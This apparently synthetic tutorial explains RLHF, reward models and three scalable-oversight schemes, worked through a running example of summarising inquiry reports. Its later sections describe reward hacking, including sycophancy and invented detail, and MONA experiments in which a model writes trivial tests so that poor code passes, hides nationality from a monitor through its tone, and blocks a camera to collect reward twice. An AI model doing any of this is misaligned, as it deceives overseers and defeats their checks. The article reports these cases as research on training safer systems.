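# Training AI on human feedback without demonstrations: recursive reward modelling, approval-based amplification and imitative amplification

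## Two ways to teach a model: examples and judgements

Recursive reward modelling, approval-based amplification and imitative amplification are proposed methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well without help. They build on a simpler practice in which a person supplies the training signal directly. The person can give the model an example of the desired behaviour to copy (a *demonstration*) or judge something the model produced (*feedback*). Feedback may be a score, a comparison between two outputs, or a verdict of right or wrong.

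Suppose a publisher wants a language model that can summarise public inquiry reports, each several hundred pages long. It could hire people to read the reports and write summaries for the model to imitate, or it could have the model write the summaries and hire people to judge them. Writing and judging summaries call for different abilities, and the model is trained differently in each case.

### Training on demonstrations

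A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability that the model would write the whole of it. Training on demonstrations adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the expert's output becomes more probable. With x for the task, y for the expert's output and π for the model, the aim is to maximise

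log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

averaged over all the demonstrations. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token of the expert's text makes its own contribution. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, this is the same objective that developers use when they first train a language model on raw text. They now apply it to a selected set of questions and answers.

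The formula doesn't measure quality. If the hired writers habitually leave out an inquiry's dissenting opinions, a model that leaves them out scores better than one that includes them. The formula counts only the probability of the expert's own text, so it gives an equally good summary in other words no more credit than a fabricated one.

### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples to copy. The model is treated as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. After the policy acts, it receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it did, and training shifts the probabilities towards actions that bring more reward.

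Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, the possible actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials the rewarded actions become more probable, until the policy turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, without anyone having to show it when to switch.

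For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is usually the complete response, which receives a single reward. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average of r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x, over responses that the policy itself writes, whereas training on demonstrations averages over texts that experts wrote. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the policy more likely to give a response that no expert would have thought of, and less likely to repeat faults it actually has.

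### From comparisons to a reward

Some tasks, such as writing a summary, have no built-in score like a video game's. People could rate every output, but reinforcement learning often needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and rating all of it by hand would take far too much human time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up an idea that others had tried on simpler problems: train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict a person's judgements, and use it to score the policy in the person's place. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating learning what the user wants, through the reward model, from learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning.

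Whoever supplies the training signal is the *overseer*: a person, a person with AI help, or an AI judge. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The policy produces two outputs for the same task.
2. The overseer says which is better. In the 2017 experiments people watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a video game or a simulated robot. They could also declare a tie, which counted half for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two, in which case the pair was left out of the data.
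3. The developers fit the reward model r so that its scores predict these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce outputs with a higher r.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps side by side, so that people kept judging fresh outputs as the policy changed.

The third step needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that the overseer prefers one output to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

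P(first preferred) = σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead gives a probability close to 1. Fitting the reward model means choosing r so that the overseer's actual choices come out as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising, over all the comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

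Suppose the overseer prefers summary A to summary B, but a poorly fitted reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5. The difference is −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27, so the reward model gave the overseer's choice a probability of only 27%. The loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31 (with natural logarithms). To reduce it, training raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradient for each score has size 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If one step moves each score by that amount, A scores 1.23 and B scores 0.77. The difference is now 0.46, the predicted probability 0.61 and the loss 0.49. If A had started two points ahead, the loss would have been only 0.13 and the gradient 0.12, so comparisons that the reward model already predicts well change it very little.

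A training step changes the reward model's parameters rather than the two scores directly, so it also shifts the scores of outputs that no overseer has seen. This is how thousands of comparisons can guide a policy through a far larger number of attempts. The scores have no absolute meaning, and adding 10 to all of them would not change any of the reward model's predictions. The preferred answer may still be bad, but Lambert notes that a comparison can be useful even when both answers are wrong.

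For language models the fourth step usually includes a brake. Developers maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from it. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

### What "feedback only" leaves out

Before anyone gives a language model feedback, it has already learned to predict the next token across a vast amount of human writing. Nobody wrote that text as a demonstration, but the model has learned from it what a question is, what a summary looks like and how English sentences are formed. "Feedback only" therefore describes only one stage of the model's training.

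Even the training that follows raw text often includes demonstrations. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model trained only on raw text may continue with similar questions about other countries. Developers commonly fix this with demonstrations before they turn to feedback. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022, was first trained on about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Only the next two stages used feedback. Comparisons on 33,000 prompts were used to fit the reward model, and reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts.

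Training on examples comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy sometimes does. A language model with random parameters would produce nonsense, and an overseer who compared two strings of it would convey almost nothing about summaries. In simple games and simulated robotics, random movements sometimes achieve a little, and feedback can build on that. "Feedback only" can be close to literally true in such settings. Christiano and colleagues, for example, trained a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons. When a language model improves through feedback alone, that stage needed no demonstrations, but the model may still have needed human examples earlier.

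### Who must be able to do what

Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task, and for some tasks no such person exists. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, which a person would struggle to steer through the right movements. Feedback requires only someone who can recognise a good result, and a person who can't steer the robot may easily see whether it has landed on its feet.

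Leike and colleagues explain the difference in terms of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a good or bad outcome. A demonstrator has to do this, at least by instinct, to act well, but an overseer who judges only the outcome can leave it to reinforcement learning. A policy that copies people also will not usually become much better than them. Leike and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favour. Human demonstrations would be unlikely to contain such a move, but a judge of the final result can still reward it.

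Some kinds of feedback don't make the overseer's job easier in this way. In some schemes, the person has to say how much better an action was than what the policy would normally have done. Leike and colleagues observe that this, like a demonstration, requires the person to know roughly what the best behaviour would be. The benefit comes from judging results, and depends on their assumption that for many tasks this is easier than producing them.

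The publisher's summaries show why that assumption may not always hold. A reader who has never opened the inquiry's report can tell whether a summary is clear, but needs to know the report to tell whether the summary leaves out the main finding. Getting to know the report may be most of the work of writing the summary.

### When the reward is wrong

A policy trained on a reward learns to do whatever earns that reward, even when the reward is assigned in error. Exploiting such errors to get a high reward is called *reward hacking*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot can earn that reward by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes.

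With a learned reward, one source of error is the reward model, which may predict the overseer's judgements badly. Lambert describes policies that repeat rare tokens because the reward model happens to score them highly. An overseer who saw this output would reject it at once, so new comparisons can correct the reward model. In the meantime, the KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift towards such outputs.

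The overseer may also be mistaken, and then a reward model can predict the overseer's judgements perfectly and still train the policy towards the wrong behaviour. If the publisher's judges have not read the inquiry's report, they may prefer a summary full of confident detail to a more cautious one, even when the detail is invented. More comparisons from the same judges would only make the reward model reproduce their mistake more accurately. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists needless length, invented justifications and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the forms of reward hacking, and each could win over a hurried reader.

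An AI judge makes systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) study this problem, called reward hacking, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and expect it to be worst where the judge is weaker than the policy. To detect it, they use mathematics problems with known correct answers, the *ground truth*. If the judge's verdicts agree less and less with those answers during training, the policy is hacking the reward. Outside such tests there are usually no known answers to check against, so the rising reward looks like success.

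### Scalable oversight and the three schemes

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. For Amodei and colleagues, the difficulty was mainly the time that judging takes. A user who spent hours inspecting an office could say how well a robot had cleaned it, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this alongside a 2022 definition from Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may surpass people at most of the skills a task requires. More time would solve the first problem but might not solve the second, because a person can study a flawed argument all day and still miss the flaw.

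Developers can choose their judges more carefully, train them and give them better reviewing tools. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) recommends such measures but considers them unlikely to be enough, because human judgement itself is limited. A more ambitious approach is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, then combine the results. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) classes both amplification and recursive reward modelling as methods of this kind. For the inquiry report, AI assistants might each compare one chapter with the summary and report any discrepancies to a person, who then judges the summary as a whole.

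The three schemes all give the overseer this sort of help, but they do not all use the same training signal:

- *Recursive reward modelling* uses feedback. Leike and colleagues propose that agents already trained by reward modelling should help the user to evaluate the next agent.
- *Approval-based amplification* also uses feedback. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines it as training a model M to maximise the approval of Amp(M), a person who works with access to M itself.
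- *Imitative amplification* uses produced answers. The person answers the question with M's help, and M learns to give the same answer. This is training on demonstrations, except that the demonstrator no longer has to manage the task alone.

The evidence on these schemes comes from theoretical arguments about what perfect training would produce, and from experiments in which a program, a human or a weaker AI model judges the answers. Deployed systems offer only indirect evidence. Leading developers use ordinary training on human feedback extensively, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such scalable oversight methods in production.

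## How the three schemes work, step by step

In all three schemes, the person gets help from the model being trained or from an earlier model produced by the same process. Hubinger writes Amp(M), the *amplification* of M, for a person working with a model M. The person can ask M one question or many, and can ignore its answers.

Amp(M) is a procedure rather than another neural network, and it is slow because every answer takes a person's time and several runs of the model. The other half of each scheme, *distillation*, trains a single fast model on Amp(M)'s output. As M improves, a person with M's help can do more, so the next round of training has a better signal.

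The person does not have to take part every time. Hubinger suggests that M could replace the person in a fixed share of cases, or more often when it is confident.

### Imitative amplification

Leike and colleagues illustrate this scheme with the question "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" Few people could answer it directly, but a person can split it into three easier questions: how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. Suppose copies of M answer six million people, two pineapples a year and two weeks. The person then calculates that people in Denmark eat 12 million pineapples a year and, since two weeks is about 1/26 of a year, that the country holds about 460,000 at any time.

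M then learns to give that answer when it sees only the original question. With q for the question and a for Amp(M)'s answer, training minimises

loss = −log p_M(a | q)

where p_M(a | q) is the probability that M gives answer a. This is the ordinary loss for training on demonstrations.

A full version of the loop appears in Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They run four processes in parallel:

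1. The system draws a question. The person asks a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, the current M answers each, and the person then writes a final answer. The system stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, the *human predictor*, learns from these transcripts to predict every decision the person made, meaning each subquestion and the final answer.
3. The human predictor takes the person's place and answers many more questions with M's help. The system keeps only each question and its final answer.
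4. M learns to predict the final answer from the question.

The human predictor is trained to minimise −log p summed over the person's decisions, each given the transcript up to that point, and M is trained to minimise the loss above. The predictor spares the person most of the work, and it should need far fewer examples than M because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep learning throughout training, since M's replies change as M improves and the person reacts to them differently.

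People do give demonstrations in this scheme, mainly of how to divide a problem. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* describes the method as demonstrating how to break a task into simpler ones instead of providing labelled data or a reward function. In the pineapple case, the person shows that stock equals yearly consumption multiplied by storage time, without needing to know Denmark's population.

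At the start, M's answers are random and don't help the person. The person can still answer some easy questions alone, and M learns to copy those answers. With M's help on easy questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones, and M learns those too. Suppose each person always asks three subquestions and every round of training is perfect. After one round, M answers as a single person would. In the second round, Amp(M) is a person with three such assistants, so M learns to match the work of four people. The figure is 13 after the third round and 29,524 after the tenth. If the rounds continued forever, M would come to match HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an endless tree of people who consult one another.

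M trains only on questions and final answers, so it doesn't have to reproduce the tree internally. In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues expect M to find shortcuts that differ from the way the person divided the problem, such as treating it as a whole. They count this as an advantage because solving the pieces separately is often much less efficient.

The scheme requires M to train on the subquestions as well as on the questions people care about. A model trained only on questions about national fruit stocks might answer poorly when asked how long a pineapple keeps. The designer has to choose a mixture of questions broad enough to cover everything the person might ask.

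The person may not have time to read a long document, so Christiano and colleagues let them look at small parts of it as needed. They hope that each round of splitting produces questions that depend on less of the document. For the public inquiry report in the previous section, "Does the summary leave out a main finding?" might be split into one question per chapter, then one per witness, until each question concerns a page or two.

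### Approval-based amplification

Here M answers first and Amp(M) judges the answer. Suppose M replies that Denmark holds five million pineapples. The person asks copies of M how many pineapples Danes eat in a year, and they answer about 12 million. At that rate, five million would last five months, but pineapples keep for only two weeks, so the person rates M's answer 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system records the question, M's answer and the rating.

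Write R(q, a) for Amp(M)'s reply to "How good is answer a to question q?" Training maximises the average of R(q, a) over the answers that M itself writes. One way to do so is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, which William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, applies to this case. M writes an answer, Amp(M) rates it, and the parameters change in proportion to

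R(q, a) × ∇ log p_M(a | q)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise log p_M fastest. Each update makes the model more likely to repeat the answer, by an amount that grows with the rating.

The person could instead compare two of M's answers, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mentions in the comments on William_S's post. The developers could also fit a reward model to the ratings and use it to train M, so that Amp(M) doesn't have to rate every answer.

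The rating is for one complete answer, and nothing that happens afterwards changes it. This kind of training is *myopic*, meaning that each step earns only its own immediate rating. A language model still writes the answer one token at a time, which Shah describes as a small reinforcement learning problem inside the step. The situation is the question plus the unfinished answer, each action adds a word, and the only reward comes when the answer ends. Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, calls the overall problem a "contextual bandit", in which the learner sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward, and its action doesn't affect the next situation.

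William_S was puzzled about how this loop could keep improving. If M learns to choose moves in an Atari video game by maximising the overseer's ratings, it gets better at choosing moves, but that skill might not help the overseer rate them. William_S concludes that rating a move has its own subquestions. For example, the overseer may ask an assistant for the most useful information about the move's consequences. M can be trained on that question too, by maximising how useful the overseer finds the information. Better information then leads to better ratings, which train M to choose better moves.

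### One update under each scheme

Suppose M can give three answers to a question: A, B and C. Amp(M) would write B if it had to answer the question itself, but it rates A slightly higher than B when it is shown all three.

| Answer | M's probability | Amp(M)'s rating | Imitation update | Expected approval update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.058 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.095 |
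| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.153 |

The updates apply to the *logits*, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Raising one answer's logit makes that answer more probable and the others less probable. Under imitation, the target is B. The gradient of log p_M(B) is 1 − 0.5 for B's logit and, for each of the other two logits, the negative of that answer's current probability. The calculation doesn't use the ratings, so training lowers A's logit even though A is the highest-rated answer.

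The approval update depends on how each rating compares with the average. M's average rating at present is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.61

and the expected change in each logit is the answer's probability multiplied by its lead over this average. For A that gives 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.61) = 0.058, and for B it gives 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.61) = 0.095. B gains more than A at first only because M writes it more often. If one step changes each logit by exactly the amount in the table, imitation takes the probabilities to about 0.14, 0.68 and 0.18, and approval takes them to about 0.21, 0.54 and 0.25.

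Both schemes favour B at first. Under approval training, the average rating climbs as C becomes rare. Once A is more than seven times as probable as C, the average exceeds B's rating of 0.8, and training starts to make B less probable. Approval training is at its optimum when M always answers A, for an average rating of 0.9, whereas imitation is at its optimum when M always answers B.

Whether that favours approval training depends on why Amp(M) rates A so highly. A may be a better answer that the person recognises but would not have thought of, or a worse answer that looks better. The update is the same in both cases, so approval training can reward M for misleading its overseer.

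The approval figures are averages over many attempts, and single attempts are noisier. If M happens to write C, the rating of 0.1 is still positive, so plain REINFORCE changes the logits by (−0.02, −0.05, +0.07) and makes the worst answer more likely. Over many samples, A and B receive larger increases and C becomes less likely. Developers usually reduce the noise by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the average rating, which leaves the expected update unchanged. With a baseline of 0.61, the same attempt changes the logits by about (+0.10, +0.26, −0.36).

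William_S's version of the imitation update differs from the one in the table. It starts with M's answer, samples other answers, has Amp(M) rate each, keeps the best and raises the probability that M gives it. In the example, a thorough search would find A. William_S concludes that with unlimited computation and perfect distillation, imitation and approval both lead to the answer that Amp(M) rates highest.

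Shah and another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that this is not imitation. Shah called it a form of reinforcement learning that combines random search with gradients. He proposed the simpler procedure in the table, which is to ask Amp(M) the question many times, collect its answers and train M on them. Wei Dai pointed out that an overseer might deliberately limit their search for safety, and that an imitator should then copy the limited search. William_S replied that nothing stops the person in Amp(M) from searching for the best-rated answer, and that a rule against it might be hard to write without making the system less capable.

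The objection seems right as a matter of definition, but William_S's reply matters in practice because the optimum of each scheme depends on what the person does inside Amp(M). If the person rated every candidate before answering, the two schemes would have the same optimum.

According to William_S, imitation may also learn faster than approval when human data give M a good start, because M does not have to find good answers by trial and error. Approval may do better when the human answers are poor or hard to reproduce exactly. William_S was most optimistic about systems that combine the two.

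### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling trains a series of agents, A(1), A(2) and so on, each with the help of the one before. The first learns by ordinary reward modelling on a task that the user can judge alone. For each later agent, Leike and colleagues propose the following loop:

1. A(k) attempts its task and produces an outcome.
2. The user examines the outcome with help from A(k−1), which may find relevant facts, summarise long material, interpret A(k)'s internal workings or solve smaller problems that the user sets it.
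3. The system records the outcome and the user's judgement.
4. The developers fit a reward model, r_k, to these judgements. If the user compares pairs of outcomes, the loss is the one from the previous section, with the user's assisted choice deciding which outcome counts as better.
5. Reinforcement learning trains A(k) to maximise the total reward from r_k over the whole attempt.

As in ordinary reward modelling, the steps run side by side.

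Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes fantasy novels. To judge a novel, the user would have to read all of it, and training needs judgements of many drafts. Assistants could summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text than a novel, so most educated people could do it, and the user can train an assistant for it by reward modelling.

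A task may need several layers of such help. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike describes an agent that designs computer chips. Its plans would be too complicated even for an expert to follow, but the user knows which properties matter, such as how many calculations the chip can do per second and how hot it gets. An assistant writes a report on each property. If the report on heat is too difficult to judge, the user asks what would make such a report good and plans further assistants to check those things. The user continues until a person can judge every remaining task directly.

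Training then runs in the opposite order. The user first trains the assistants whose work people can judge unaided, then uses them to train the next level up, and finally trains the chip designer. Nobody could run this whole hierarchy for every attempt the designer makes, so in the distillation step of recursive reward modelling, the developers train one reward model to predict what all the people and assistants together would conclude.

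Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the outcome, the agent may push that aspect in any direction, including a bad one. For example, if no assistant checks whether a novel copies existing books, a novel assembled from other writers' best chapters could score well on plot, grammar, characters and prose, and training would reinforce the copying. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a breakdown of the evaluation while another looks for omissions. In the interview, Leike expected human experts to write the breakdowns at first, for hierarchies of perhaps three to five levels, and agents to propose them only in the far future.

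In recursive reward modelling, the user divides only the evaluation of a task, not the task itself. When the 2018 paper came out, one reader took the scheme to mean that an agent asked for 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 would work out 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 separately and add the results. Leike replied, in the discussion below *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), that this describes imitating an expert's reasoning. In recursive reward modelling, one agent might propose a plan and an assistant might name the plan's greatest weakness. The user would decide whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judge the plan accordingly. The scheme doesn't prescribe how the first agent arrives at its plan, although the user may give feedback on that too.

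This depends on the assistants being right often enough. An assistant that often misses plot holes gives the user bad information, so the user rewards novels that have them, and an agent trained on that reward may later become an assistant. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow from level to level or training can reduce them, for example by using several assistants or training some to look for mistakes.

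Hubinger redraws the scheme in the notation of amplification by treating the agents as one model, M, at successive times. Leike and colleagues allow this, but they also allow separate models for separate tasks. In Hubinger's version, M is trained on a reward model fitted to the judgements of Amp(M). This closely resembles approval-based amplification with a reward model added. The remaining difference is the time horizon of the reward.

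### Immediate ratings and whole outcomes

Suppose a task takes two steps, and the first step commits the model to one of two paths. The steps on path one get ratings of 0.6 and then 0.2, a total of 0.8. The steps on path two get 0.4 and then 0.9, a total of 1.3.

Myopic training uses only the ratings of the first step, 0.6 and 0.4, so M learns to take path one. Training on the whole outcome uses the totals, so M learns to take path two. If M starts out equally likely to take either path, the expected myopic update raises the logit of path one by 0.05 and lowers that of path two by the same amount. With whole-outcome reward, the expected update is 0.125 in favour of path two.

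The overseer can change the myopic result by rating the first step for what it makes possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write this as a sum:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. An overseer who correctly expects 0.2 on path one and 0.9 on path two gives their first steps 0.8 and 1.3, and myopic training takes path two. The forecast can be quite inaccurate, as long as it puts the second step of path two ahead by more than 0.2.

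So the two kinds of training handle credit assignment differently. With whole-outcome reward, reinforcement learning finds by trial and error that the weak-looking first step leads to a better outcome, whereas with myopic training the overseer has to know this in advance. Leike and colleagues see this as the main drawback of myopic methods, because it limits the agent's ingenuity and leaves the user responsible for avoiding harmful long-term effects. They still think such methods may suffice where people can easily see which actions help. Hubinger likewise expects recursive reward modelling to learn long-term strategies that approval-based amplification would not encourage. The difference disappears when the task is a single answer to a single question, because there is no later step.

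Letting reinforcement learning assign the credit has a drawback too, because a single reward at the end of a task gives the agent less information about each step as tasks grow longer. For this reason, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, treats credit assignment as the central technical problem in training them. Developers can add judgements of individual steps, but these may conflict with the final result. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore bases credit on the outcome and uses the step judgements only to decide how to divide that credit.

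Safety is another reason to prefer immediate ratings. The 0.9 on path two may be a mistake. If the first step on that path made the overseer easier to fool at the second, whole-outcome reward would teach the model to take the first step because it had that effect. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, where the model needs at least two steps working together to obtain the undeserved reward.

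They tested it on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash with a two-step programming task. The model first wrote tests for a program and received reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. It then wrote the program and received reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Myopic training with the same rewards produced a lower measured reward but better programs.

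In another experiment, the model decided on loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor didn't catch. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The myopically trained model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

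The researchers built these environments to make hacking possible. In the programming task, they also told the model to behave as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The experiments show that myopic training can remove a particular incentive, but they don't measure how common such hacks are elsewhere.

The benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its success became the approval for the first step. The hack returned, because the model learned to encode nationality in a way the frozen copy picked up. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, rather than what happened after it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces another of their experiments, in which an agent can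 block a camera to collect the same reward twice, and begins to test learned approval. As approval depends more on results, the method becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning, and its protection may weaken.

The horizon can be an intermediate length. In the original camera experiment, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly when the approval was accurate. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to succeed, but when the horizon was too long, it learned to block the camera. Even with a large amount of noise, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon that was long enough for the agent to succeed but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

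Myopic training does not stop an agent from seeking high approval by bad means within a single step, as David Lindner, who worked on the method, told the podcast AXRP (2025). In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough to judge accurately. They also accept a loss of performance, since an overseer would be unlikely to have approved AlphaGo's famous surprising move before seeing its result. In early 2025 they did not recommend the method for the AI systems of that time.

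### What the schemes ask of people

The three loops put different demands on the person at their centre.

| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's main work | Split questions and combine the replies | Rate M's answers with M's help | List what matters and judge outcomes with assistants' help |
| Must the person produce an answer? | Yes, with help | No | No |
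| Who works out which early steps pay off? | The person, with help | The person, with help | Reinforcement learning |

Leike and colleagues think that imitating expert reasoning may be less economically competitive than recursive reward modelling, because a person who cannot say how to divide a problem may still be able to judge a solution to it. They add that this depends on how good the expert's reasoning is and on whether judging a solution to the task is easier than producing one. But they expect imitation to produce agents that people can understand and trust more easily, because the agents learn from reasoning that a person has carried out.

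Recursive reward modelling still requires the user to break the evaluation into parts and know how to weigh the results. For the chip, the user needs to know which properties matter and how much heat is acceptable in exchange for speed, but doesn't need to be able to design the chip.

### Is recursive reward modelling a form of iterated amplification?

As soon as Leike and colleagues published their proposal in November 2018, researchers asked whether it was a subset of Christiano's agenda. Wei Dai raised the question below Vika's announcement of the paper on the forum LessWrong, because Christiano had already written about applying reward modelling recursively. If it was a subset, Wei Dai was glad that the agenda would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind would probably not offer a separate approach to alignment soon.

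Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure". While developing the idea, he and his colleagues had understood amplification to mean something quite different, which their paper calls imitating expert reasoning. If amplification meant a broad framework for training with a person in the loop, it seemed to him to include recursive reward modelling, debate (a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge) and even AlphaGo, and it was not obvious to him what it excluded.

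Christiano replied that *iterated amplification* is a very general framework with two parts. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and calling on the agent for each one. Distillation uses the stronger system to train an efficient agent. Each part takes the other's output as its input. He wrote that recursive reward modelling fits this description, though as he understood it Leike's group had arrived at it mostly independently. He did not think that debate fits in any obvious way, or that a human is essential to the framework. He meant the concept as a tool for analysis, not as a claim to have come first.

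The paper had already described recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. The confusion came from using one name for both the general framework and its imitative version. Christiano said in the 2019 discussion below William_S's post that he usually mentioned reinforcement learning as the intended method of distillation, so he did not treat imitation as the standard form. The 2018 experiments on iterated amplification nevertheless trained the model by imitation. Christiano and colleagues listed this as one of their simplifications, because they suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified overseer.

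## What each scheme would produce if training were perfect

Each of the three schemes sets a target that training approaches but never quite reaches. Much of the early debate was about the target itself, because if even a perfectly trained model would be dangerous, better training would only move real models closer to that dangerous target.

Hubinger calls this question *outer alignment*. It is about whether people would like a model that really pursued the goal that training sets. *Inner alignment* is about whether training produces such a model, or one that scored well in training but pursues some other goal.

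### Outer alignment at optimum

In 2020 Hubinger proposed a sharper test. Write L(M) for the loss of a model M, and L* for the lowest loss that any model could have. (For a scheme that maximises reward, the loss is the reward with its sign reversed.) A loss function is *outer aligned at optimum* if

every model M with L(M) = L* is at least trying to do what we want.

The word "every" makes the test strict. Suppose the publisher's judges give their top rating to two summaries of the inquiry report, one accurate and one with an invented finding. A model that writes the invented finding gets the best possible score, so the loss function fails the test, even if training would usually produce a model that writes the accurate summary. The word "trying" makes the test more lenient. A perfect imitator of people would repeat their honest mistakes, and Hubinger did not want to count those as misalignment.

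Taken literally, the definition may be impossible to satisfy. One commenter described two models that give identical answers, but one of them first breaks into the computer it runs on. A loss computed from the answers would be the same for both. Hubinger replied that a model's output should include every way it affects the world. The definition can then be satisfied, but practical loss functions score only the answers, so the arguments below assume that a model does nothing except answer.

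Goodhart's law is why Hubinger studies an optimum that nobody will reach. It is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. A weak model may be able to please the publisher's judges only with accurate summaries, because it can't invent convincing detail. A stronger model trained on the same ratings can invent that detail and so please them with inaccurate summaries. If a loss function is aligned at its optimum, a model that reaches the optimum will behave well, though one that gets a low loss without reaching it may still behave badly.

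### The three limiting trees

Imitative amplification stops changing M once M gives the same answers as a person with M's help:

M(q) = Amp(M)(q) for every question q

Christiano described a system with this property, called HCH, in 2016. A person called Hugh has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

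Substituting the equation into itself shows why the result is a tree of people. M answers the question about Denmark's pineapples as a person would after asking M about the population, the yearly consumption and the storage time. M answers the question about storage time, in turn, as a person would after asking M some easier questions. The same is true of every question further down the tree.

The equation alone does not always determine the answer. If Hugh passes a question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer satisfies the equation. The questions have to get easier until a person can answer them alone, and training has to start with those and move up to harder ones. Hubinger notes that the optimum is exactly HCH only if the dataset keeps growing as training proceeds.

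For approval-based amplification, call the model after round n M(n). Perfect training gives

M(n)(q) = the answer a with the highest R(q, a)

where R(q, a) is the rating from a person who has M(n−1) to help. That helper was itself the product of an earlier round, so its answers maximise the rating of a person with M(n−2) to help. Hubinger unrolls this into a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model gives whatever answer the person and models below it would rate highest.

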